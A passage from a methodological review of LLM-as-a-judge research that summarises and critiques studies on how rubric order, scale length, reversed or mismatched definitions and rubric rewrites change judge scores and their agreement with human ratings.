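Li, Dou and colleagues kept five levels throughout and changed only how the prompt presented them. The original prompt listed the level descriptions from 1 to 5. The edited versions listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. Another version added a reference answer with a score of 5. The judges date from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the percentage of scores that differed from those under the original prompt, for 2,780 answers from one benchmark:

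| Judge | From 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral Small | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

The judges ran at temperature 0, but without reruns of the original prompt we can't tell how much of the change in scores is noise. Letters may also change what the points on the scale mean, since people have firm ideas from school about how good a C is.

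Agreement with human ratings changed far less than the scores did. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's scores, but its Spearman correlation with human ratings (the correlation between the two rankings) rose only from 0.567 to 0.584.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as a descending order, letters or Roman numerals, but the evidence for this is weak. On the same benchmark, Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's correlation by less than 0.01 and lowered Qwen3 32B's by almost 0.03. Li, Dou and colleagues also warn against random order, but it gave GPT-4o a correlation of 0.595, higher than it reached with any of the formats they recommend.

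The reference answer had the largest effect on most judges, but the original prompt contained no reference answer, so the last column combines the effect of adding an answer with the effect of giving it a score. The team also tried reference answers worth 1 to 4 points, which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote to fit the level descriptions. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges then tended to give other answers a similar score. The weaker references differed in content as well as score, so the score alone may not explain why the ratings moved towards it. A cleaner test would label the same answer a 2 in one prompt and a 4 in another. If an evaluator includes a reference, a full-mark answer is the best choice on this evidence, since it gave the highest or nearly the highest agreement with people.

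Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat the rubric as a multiple-choice question and find that judges favour certain positions in the list of score descriptions. They rotated the five descriptions so that each appeared equally often in each position. A judge that ignored position would therefore choose each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B showed the opposite bias, choosing the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, while GPT-OSS 120B stayed close to 20% for both. With the descriptions in the usual order from 1 to 5, these biases would raise Gemma's scores and lower GPT-OSS 20B's.

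Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging scores over different orders worked better. Using three orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders gave, whereas running one order ten times gave only 8%. Repeating the same prompt reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't remove bias caused by the prompt's layout.

Xu and colleagues also chose the best of four texts in two ways, using scores from a single order and scores averaged over ten orders, and the winner differed for 15% to 41% of prompts. This range probably overstates the effect of order, because whole-number scores from a single order often tie and averaging breaks the ties.

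When a prompt asks an LLM judge to rate several criteria, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

### How many points to use

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson correlation, drops when one rater is consistently stricter. Agreement between the average human and the average model was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

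The paper concludes that 0–5 is the best choice overall, but its advantage over 0–100 is small and doesn't hold for every task. For chatbot answers, 0–10 did best, with 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100. The comparison used only 25 items per task, so these differences are weak grounds for choosing a scale.

The same study compared each model's ratings across scales, using many more items. The average intraclass correlation was 0.95 for toxicity and 0.74 for chatbot answers. Toxicity ratings look far more stable here than in Jo and colleagues' experiment. This may be partly because none of these scales had negative numbers. An intraclass correlation is also higher when the texts differ widely in toxicity.

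A longer scale adds less detail than its length suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 candidate texts for training a model. Scores on the 0–100 scale were only as detailed as scores spread evenly over 7 to 12 levels, two to three times the equivalent number for the 1–5 scale. With a yes/no verdict, several candidates shared the top score for 77% to 78% of prompts, so most selections depended on chance.

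The yes/no format ranked best by Kendall's tau-b, which adjusts for ties, but last by tau-a, which doesn't. Tau-b is therefore a poor basis for choosing a scale when an evaluator has to pick one winner, because the adjustment hides ties that someone will have to break at random. The choice of scale may still matter little for the final product. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 models on the selected texts and couldn't detect any difference in quality between the scoring formats.

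## Experiments that give the judge a reversed or mismatched definition

Researchers test whether a judge uses a definition by changing what the definition means and checking whether the scores change to match. Tests in which the score should stay the same can't show this, because a judge that ignores its instructions can pass all of them. Small judges often keep their old verdicts after the definition changes. Stronger judges mostly apply the new meaning, though the usual meaning of a familiar name or number still influences their answers.

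### Reversing the criterion or the answer

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, as a judge on medical conversations from HealthBench. The judge read a conversation, an answer and one criterion, and decided whether the answer met the criterion. Two experiments made changes that should have changed the verdict every time. In one, another small model, Mistral 7B, rewrote the criteria of 1,000 conversations to mean the opposite, while the answers stayed the same. In the other, the criterion stayed the same, and Mistral wrote two answers for each of 493 conversations, one to meet the criterion and one to violate it.

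| What changed | Who wrote the answers | Verdict changed as expected | "Not met" both times | "Met" both times | Changed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Gemma 7B | 16.8% | 82.4% | 0.8% | – |
| Criterion | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2% | 64.7% | 3.1% | – |
| Answer | Mistral 7B | 37.7% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

The results for reversed criteria are weaker evidence than they look, because some reversals may not be exact opposites. Suppose a criterion is "tells the patient to see a doctor today" and Mistral's version is "tells the patient not to see a doctor". An answer that never mentions doctors fails both, so a careful judge would mark both "not met". If every reversal had been an exact opposite, half of the correct verdicts would have been "met". The judge gave that verdict only 9% of the time for Gemma's answers and 19% for Llama's. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed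 criteria by hand, but they could easily have accepted a pair like the one about doctors.

The judge said "met" about half the time when the answers changed, so a bias toward "not met" doesn't explain its verdicts alone. Its verdicts may have depended on the general quality of Gemma's and Llama's answers, whatever the criterion was. Without human verdicts on the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the judge and how much to the reversals.

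The result for reversed answers is harder to excuse. The judge was right on about 60% of individual answers, compared with 50% for random guessing. Guessing would also have produced the expected change in 25% of pairs and the wrong change in another 25%. Some of Mistral's answers may not have turned out as intended, although the team inspected those by hand too. Bagaria and colleagues also list a temperature of 1 for all their model queries, so random variation between runs probably caused some of the changes in both directions.

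### Predicting the verdict without the answer

The same team trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. The classifier was based on PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on medical papers. On criteria held back from training, its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "met" and the accuracy on "not met", so a classifier that always gives the same verdict gets 50%.

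Plain accuracy would be misleading here, as it was for toxicity labels. The classifier correctly predicted 82.6% of the verdicts on Gemma's answers, but always predicting the more common verdict would have been correct for 89.4% of the main HealthBench set.

A correct verdict can sometimes be predicted from the criterion alone because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Nearly every answer to a medical question "advises the patient to seek help if symptoms get worse", while few "name a second drug and its starting dose". Bagaria and colleagues argue instead that such predictions shouldn't be possible, so the criteria must contain unintended signals. The criteria that the judge marked "not met" were longer on average, which fits a difference in difficulty, since a longer criterion probably demands more.

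Bagaria and colleagues recognise that difficulty could explain the predictions, and they offer the reversal experiments to rule this out. Those experiments suggest that the judge often misreads the evidence, but they don't show that it takes its verdicts from the wording of the criteria. A more direct test would train the same classifier on doctors' verdicts about the same answers. If it predicted the doctors' verdicts as well as it predicts the judge's, the predictability would come from the criteria and the answers. If it predicted the judge's mistakes, that would support their inference.

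### Stronger judges

Larger judges did much better in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), though the models are now old. The team paired each request with two answers and two criteria, and each criterion favoured a different answer. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion was the use of nutritional and historical facts, and the other was discussion of the effect on the food industry. A judge that ignored the criterion would be right half the time.

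They also took pairs from an existing benchmark and told the judge to look for bad examples and rate poor answers higher. This should lower agreement with the benchmark's original choices.

| Judge | Correct choice under paired criteria | Agreement with the original choices, no added criterion | Agreement when told to reward bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 85.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 91.6% | 30.8% |
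| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.0% | 88.3% | 86.5% |

If GPT-4 Turbo had reversed all its choices, its agreement would have fallen to 14.6%, so it followed the instruction most of the time. The 8B model's choices barely changed. Yet when the choice was between two sensible criteria, it usually followed the one it was given, which suggests that it can apply a criterion but has difficulty preferring a bad answer. A test that only reverses definitions may therefore understate how well a small judge follows ordinary ones.

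The paired criteria were deliberately easy. GPT-4 Turbo generated them through a process that avoided ambiguous cases, and people chose the intended answer for 97 of 100 samples. Real criteria often overlap, and an evaluator's new definition may change the right answer for only a few texts.

Qwen2.5 32B, a larger model from the same family as Bagaria and colleagues' judge, also did well at comparing answers. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), it scored 2,830 pairs of answers against rubrics written for individual users and preferred the same answer as the human raters in 97.5% of pairs. But it gave the worse answers an average score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people gave them 0.12, so its pass or fail verdicts could still often be wrong. The two studies differ in model size, material and scoring method, so we can't tell which of these caused their results to differ.

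Judges probably resist reversed definitions partly because they favour the answers people usually like. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested Qwen3 judges of several sizes with explicit criteria. The judges could follow criteria that favoured either the more or the less popular answer, but they were consistently less accurate when the criterion favoured the less popular one. The paper attributes this to training that teaches models majority preferences.

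### Definitions from another dataset

Evaluators seldom reverse a criterion, but they often use a definition that is slightly wrong for their purpose. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied this with five collections of online messages that people had labelled for toxicity, hate speech or offensive language. Nine models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, labelled 1,000 messages from each collection.

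Each model was first given only the name of the quality it had to judge, such as "toxic". Other prompts added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples, or both. Six more prompts used definitions from outside the dataset. Each model also rated its confidence in each label from 0 to 100.

"You're useless, uninstall the game" is an insult, but it doesn't attack anyone's race, religion or gender. It should count as toxic under a broad definition and not as hate speech under a narrow one. If models ignored the definition, the share of messages they flagged would stay the same. In fact it moved in the expected direction:

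| Definition supplied | What it covers | Messages flagged, compared with human labels | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech | Attacks on identity groups | 12.1 points too few | 88.1 |
| Fox News hate speech | Attacks on identity | 7.2 points too few | 90.6 |
| GameTox toxicity | Insults, threats and hate | 0.5 points too many | 86.5 |
| OLID offensive language | Insults, threats and profanity | 5.1 points too many | 89.1 |
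| General toxicity | Anything rude enough to drive people away | 8.8 points too many | 85.0 |
| Gaming toxicity | Open and implied insults, sarcasm | 13.1 points too many | 88.5 |

This movement barely shows in average accuracy, which was 80.3% with only the name, 82.0% with the matching definition and 80.0% with mismatched ones. Most messages in these collections are harmless, and a harmless one such as "good game, everyone" gets the same label under all six definitions, so even a badly chosen definition leaves most labels correct.

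On Fox News comments that people had labelled for hate speech, accuracy was 61.6% with the gaming definition and 78.4% with the one from Twitter. The Twitter definition counts as mismatched in the experiment, but it describes almost the same thing as the definition written for the Fox News comments.

Casanova and colleagues report slightly better results with the Fox News definition as a mismatched definition on other collections (82.6% on average) than with matching definitions (82.0%). The comparison isn't fair because only the second average includes the Fox News comments, one of the hardest collections.

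The paper's headline result is that new prompts corrected only 34.8% of the labels that models had got wrong with the name alone. This figure combines prompts with the right definition, prompts with the wrong definition and prompts with examples, so it isn't the success rate of the right definition, but other results allow an estimate of that rate. The right definition changed 11.3% of labels and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Because the labels are yes or no, each change either fixes a label or breaks one, so the definition fixed about 6.5% of all labels and broke about 4.8%. With the name alone, 19.7% of labels were wrong, so the right definition corrected about a third of them, close to the combined figure.

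Models were less likely to correct errors they had been sure of. They corrected 51.8% of errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, and 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90. In a separate test, models received examples, then the right definition, then a request to reconsider, and corrected only 8.5% of their high-confidence errors. In some of these cases the human label may be wrong, and a better definition shouldn't make the model match it.

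Confidence scores also didn't help identify a wrong definition. They averaged 87.0 with no definition and stayed between 85.0 and 90.6 with the mismatched ones. A model can reasonably give a high confidence score when it judges that an insult isn't hate speech under the definition it was given, but that score doesn't reflect whether the evaluator pasted in the right definition.

### A word's learned meaning against the supplied one

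Casanova and colleagues suggest that the meaning of "toxic" a model learned in training competes with the definition in the prompt, and that both affect the label. This would explain the uncorrected errors. It would also explain why, in the experiments that added detail, a criterion's name alone had most of the effect of the full instruction.

To test the idea, the team asked each model what makes content toxic and measured how closely its explanation matched each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 across 54 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was 0.53 when the prompt also contained the definition and examples, though it should have disappeared if the supplied definition had simply replaced the one the model had learned. But the calculation controls for differences between datasets,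 not between models, so a generally better model could both explain toxicity and label it more accurately.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, put names and definitions in direct conflict. They took codebooks for political texts and attached each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". A model that followed the definitions would label a rally "march". These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, from 200 texts per collection and one rearrangement of the labels:

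| Texts | Labels in the codebook | Followed the supplied definition | Kept the name's old meaning | Chose another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of US protests | 8 | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 49 | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

The model kept to the old meaning in all three collections, even though it is much larger than Bagaria and colleagues' judge. But the instruction is odd, and a human coder who found the definition of a rally under "march" might assume that someone had mixed up the lines and keep using the ordinary meanings. Mishra and colleagues point out that their test doesn't cover new category boundaries, such as a codebook rule that a march counts only if it has more than 100 people. Evaluators who write their own metrics mostly make changes of that kind.

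Examples that match a new definition can help a model apply it. When Mistral 7B was given the rearranged definitions with examples that still had their old labels, its F1 against the new labels was about 0.02. With the same examples relabelled to match the definitions, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. An evaluator who revises a definition but leaves the old scored examples in the prompt may therefore keep measuring the old criterion.

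Extra training on the original human labels had the opposite effect. It made two small models more accurate with the normal codebook, but with the rearranged one, the share of their labels that kept the old meaning rose by 5 to 29 percentage points. The training had little consistent effect on how often the models followed the definitions they were given.

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When they gave a definition that made no sense, describing a "contradiction" as a statement that must be true, GPT-4 declined to answer, while the three smaller models still gave labels. An evaluator would notice a refusal, but could easily miss a judge that ignores the definition and uses the word's usual meaning.

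### Why a steady judge can be a bad one

Suppose an evaluator changes the definition of readability from "short words and sentences" to "a ten-year-old can understand it", and the new definition should change the scores of 60 texts out of 100. Two invented judges score all 100 under the old definition, a paraphrase of it, and the new definition:

| Judge | Scores changed by the paraphrase | Scores changed by the new definition |
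|---|---|---|
| Reads only the word "readability" | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the definition | 10 | 55 |

A paraphrase test alone would favour the judge that ignores the definition. That judge's scores may even agree fairly well with human ratings if the standard of readability it applies matches most people's. The other judge's scores vary more across paraphrases, but only that judge can measure what the evaluator asked for.

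Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, found a similar pattern in newer judges by reversing the meaning of the numbers. The usual rubric had 5 as the best score, and the reversed one had 1 as the best. The criterion stayed the same, so a judge that read the labels would print a different number for the same opinion. The team converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6 and compared them with the originals. These are the results for summaries:

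| Judge | Same score when rerun | Same score after reversal and conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% |

Of the four judges, Gemma gave the most consistent scores on reruns, but reversing the scale lowered its agreement by 17 percentage points, compared with about 4 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Qwen. On a benchmark with a ten-point scale, Gemma's agreement fell by 33 percentage points. GPT-5.4's small drop suggests that a strong judge can mostly set aside the usual meaning of a 5. The test is lenient, though, because 3 is the middle of a five-point scale in either direction, so a judge that ignored the reversed labels would still appear to agree with itself on every text it rated 3.

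A verdict can also be stable because the judge follows a rule of its own. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* describes 577 verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, although the rubric didn't determine a winner. In every case, the judge had picked the answer that met more of the criteria, which the experiment did not allow.

A change in scores does not prove that a judge reads the definition either. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models using a detailed codebook for classifying political events. Reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2% of the labels, although the definitions stayed the same. The models also did badly when the team attached the definitions to different names, but that result is hard to interpret because some instructions and examples still used the old names. If a new definition changes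 a fifth of a judge's labels, an evaluator needs to know how many would have changed from reordering alone before concluding that the judge understood the definition.

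## Experiments that edit rubrics and compare the scores with human ratings

An LLM judge can follow its rubric and still give scores that people would reject. To test whether a better rubric brings the judge's scores closer to human ratings, researchers edit the rubric, keep the human ratings fixed, and measure agreement before and after. Adding a few scored examples often improves agreement slightly. Having a model expand the criteria has reduced it severely, and splitting a rubric into many small questions often reduces it too. Rewriting unclear clauses can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people, possibly because human raters follow conventions that the rubric leaves out.

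### Edits to an essay rubric

Huynh and colleagues used student essays that people had scored. Some raters gave each essay one overall score, and others scored it on separate criteria such as ideas and word choice. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, then scored the essays under several versions of the raters' rubrics. The human raters had used only the original versions.

For the separate criteria, the batch version asked for every score in one request, and the separate version used a new request for each criterion. The edited version kept the separate requests and added three scored essays (good, middling and poor) and some background from the raters' instructions, such as the rule that an unfinished essay gets credit for what the student did complete. The table gives Kendall's tau with the human ratings for a set of persuasive essays:

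| Criterion | GPT-4o: batch | Separate | Edited | Llama: batch | Separate | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organization | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.524 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.455 | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.512 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

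The edits raised GPT-4o's tau for ideas from 0.474 to 0.552. If there were no ties, this would mean it ranked about 78% of essay pairs in the same order as the raters, up from 74%. But Llama already scored 0.552 with no examples, and the edits lowered its tau for organization, word choice and sentence fluency. The edits may have corrected a tendency in GPT-4o that Llama didn't have. Llama improved more when each criterion was sent in a separate request, which prevents a judge's score on one criterion from affecting its score on the next.

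The gains were smaller on two other sets, in which students answered questions about a passage. On one, GPT-4o's tau for content was 0.696 with the batch version and 0.698 with the edited version. The edited version added both the examples and the background, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

The rubrics for overall scores came with 10 to 18 scored example essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on the persuasive essays and from 0.695 to 0.687 on the second set, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. Only the examples in the first two sets come with explanations of their scores, so Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may matter more than the scores. The third rubric is also the only one written for a specific essay question, which could explain the difference instead.

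### One overall score or many small ones

On the persuasive essays, GPT-4o's tau was 0.437 for the overall score and 0.464 for ideas in the batch version. This difference doesn't show that separate criteria work better, because the two figures use different human ratings and the instructions differed. Raters who gave overall scores had to ignore spelling and grammar, while "conventions" was one of the separate criteria.

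Huynh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by checking both methods against the same human scores. Three experts had scored 250 chatbot answers from 1 to 5 for how well they followed instructions. The LLM judges either gave an overall score or answered yes/no questions, such as whether every chapter in a list had a description. GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.536 with the experts' overall scores. The share of questions it answered "yes" had a tau of 0.474 when each question was in a separate request and 0.340 when all the questions were in one request. Llama's figures were 0.470, 0.421 and 0.183. With all the questions in one request, the judges heavily favoured "yes".

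Part of the loss may come from how the small verdicts are combined. Scoring by the share of "yes" answers weights every question equally, so a response that meets four formatting rules but fails a fifth question about its topic gets 80%. Huynh and colleagues ranked one essay above another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. An essay with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 therefore doesn't rank above one with five 3s, though most teachers would prefer the first. They chose this rule to avoid making up weights for the criteria, but it tended to lower agreement with the overall human scores.

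Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways to present a rubric:

- Single rubric: the experts' rubric, unchanged, in one request.
- List of items: a separate yes/no request for each item, with the results added up.
- Decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric with more rules, examples and a role for the judge.
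- DSPy: software that revises the prompt automatically to reduce errors on practice texts, which in this case models had written and scored.

The table gives the average difference between the experts' scores and those of five models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 families, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 6, a one-point difference counts as 0.2.

| Texts | Single rubric | List of items | Decomposition | Metaprompting | DSPy |
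|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.129 | – | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.258 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.119 | – | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.205 |
| Answers to biology questions | 0.168 | 0.146 | – | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| Logs of an AI agent ordering DNA | 0.058 | 0.092 | – | 0.117 | 0.190 |

The unchanged rubric did best on three of the four. For biology, where the experts' own rubrics were lists of up to 22 items, checking the items one at a time helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. That comparison used only 48 answers.

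Some of the worst results probably come from individual prompts that failed. With the metaprompted rubric for harmful requests, four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437, and with the DSPy prompt for DNA orders, four had an error of 0.188. Such different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so each prompt probably pushed them towards nearly the same scores. The comparison is a good reason to test an elaborate prompt against the plain rubric, but it doesn't show that elaboration always does this much harm.

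Dev and colleagues also report that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that reduction is relative to weaker judge models, not to the other four methods.

### Examples, expansions and partial credit

The benchmark *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests reports that AI agents write in answer to 101 research questions. People wrote all of its 2,593 criteria, and nine annotators judged whether the reports met them. The researchers tried two changes to the criteria. One added a few short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy. The other had a model rewrite each criterion with extra qualifiers and examples.

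They measured agreement with macro F1, which scores the judge separately on each possible verdict and averages the results. For each verdict, the judge loses marks both for using it wrongly and for missing cases where people used it. These are the results for yes/no verdicts:

| Reports written by | Criteria without examples | With short examples | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
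| Google's agent | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI's agent | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Adding short examples raised agreement with human ratings by one to three points, while having a model rewrite the criteria lowered it by about 20. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. For example, a criterion might change from "mentions the cost of the treatment" to "a detailed, sourced estimate of the cost, including insurance". A report that gives one price meets the first and fails the second, so a judge that follows the new text perfectly will disagree with people who used the old one. If this is the main cause, agreement falls because of the added requirements, and a longer criterion with the same requirements might not lower it.

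Partial credit also lowered agreement. When the judges chose between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57. When Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", it rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

The rise alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose people rate three items as satisfied, partial and not satisfied, and the judge swaps the last two ratings. The judge agrees with them on one item out of three when partial credit is a separate category, and on all three when the two lower categories are merged, even though its judgements haven't changed. Merging also removes the distinction between a weak attempt and no attempt. In this benchmark, the three agents ranked in the same order with or without merging.

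### Rubrics written by models from scratch

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to invent their own criteria. Given a description of a task, each model wrote names, definitions and scales for judging it. The models usually produced five to seven criteria per task, and most corresponded to something in the human rubric. For everyday conversation, GPT-4o's list included relevance, depth, politeness and humour.

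The five models applied some of these criteria much more consistently than others. When they scored conversations with the criteria Llama had written, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.73 and 0.81. With GPT-4o's criteria, it ranged from 0.39 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. For summaries of biomedical papers, alpha never exceeded 0.18 with either model's criteria, and for GPT-4o's "terminology use" it was −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

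The same weakness appeared with rubrics written by people. The models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.82 for conversations, but at −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries. A better rubric is unlikely to close this gap.

Siro and colleagues conclude that models apply their own criteria more effectively than human ones. Their main evidence, the correlation between a model's scores with and without examples, is mixed. All five models scored news summaries more consistently when using their own criteria, but scored conversations less consistently. On conversations, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.57 using its own criteria and 0.93 using the human ones.

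Consistency of this kind also can't show that the scores are right. The human ratings cover only the human criteria, so an evaluator who uses GPT-4o's "humour" criterion has none to compare its scores with. Sharing a name with a human criterion isn't enough to make the ratings comparable, since "fluency" had many meanings in the papers that Howcroft and colleagues examined.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

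An evaluator without human ratings might take disagreement among several judges as a sign that a criterion is unclearly worded. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with five recent judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

A model first split each rubric into short clauses, and every judge marked practice texts as passing or failing each clause. The disagreement rate for a clause on a given text is the share of judge pairs that disagree. Five judges form ten pairs, so if three pass the text and two fail it, six pairs disagree and the rate is 0.6. The model then rewrote the clauses with the highest rates, averaged over the practice texts, up to half of the clauses in a rubric and never more than five. Its input included the judges' reasons but no human ratings.

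Adding detail or examples almost anywhere might raise agreement, so Han and Kim included a control in which the same model used the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of clauses, drawn at random from those not in dispute. If both versions had raised agreement equally, choosing the disputed clauses would have made no difference.

They also preregistered the experiment, meaning that they fixed the hypotheses, the tests and the smallest rise in alpha that would count (0.05) before collecting any results. The plan sat in their own version-control system, not in a public registry. These are the results on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that three experts had rated on four criteria:

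| Rubric version | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| A published judging prompt | 0.541 | 0.506 |
| Rewritten once by a model | 0.570 | 0.501 |
| Split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Split, disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Split, other clauses rewritten (control) | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 over the original (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). The control barely changed alpha, even though more of its clauses received examples (16 of 23, against 12 of 23). Disagreement among the judges therefore identified clauses that they read differently.

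Agreement with the experts didn't improve. Tau changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss is possible. Tau was 0.022 lower with the disputed clauses rewritten than with the control, and the interval for that difference only just included zero.

Suppose a clause requires a summary to "contain the important information". Some judges require every event in the article, while others accept the main one. Rewriting the clause to specify either reading will make the judges agree, but it may not be the reading the experts used, which only they know. Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human ratings or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

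On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement changed clearly. Alpha fell by 0.012, and agreement with doctors fell by 0.023 in macro F1, a drop that was no longer significant after correcting for nine tests. The procedure had little chance to work there, since it rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria, those five covered 15% of the test items, and none of them received examples. On USR, a small set of conversations, alpha rose by 0.027, too little to count under the plan, and the judges had already agreed fairly well before the rewrite. These null results don't show that the method fails on such texts, but they mean it has succeeded on only one dataset.

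In Han and Kim's experiment, having a model rewrite the criteria once, without information about disagreements, changed agreement with humans by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, a model's rewriting had lowered agreement by about 20 points. Han and Kim told the model not to add anything new to the criteria, and they also used a more recent model, so either difference could explain the gap.

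Judges can also agree on a plain mistake, and their agreement can then be mistaken for evidence that the criterion is clear. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. During the preliminary checks, Haiku and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of questions. Haiku correctly explained that the reply failed, but still gave the verdict "met". Luna gave a score without an explanation.

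### What judges share with one another

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of this kind, studied 42 judges on texts in eight languages used in India. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed among themselves. Most of this gap disappeared on the one rubric with a checkable answer. Averaging the judges' scores on the subjective rubrics didn't bring them closer to people's ratings, because the average moved towards the standard the judges shared.

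Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar gap with a very different kind of judge in the mix. They compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The table gives the average quadratic-weighted kappa between pairs of judges, and between the judges and the human ratings:

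| Texts | Among judges | Judges with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners of English | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Single chatbot turns | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Conversations based on supplied facts | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Conversations between invented personas | 0.61 | 0.50 |

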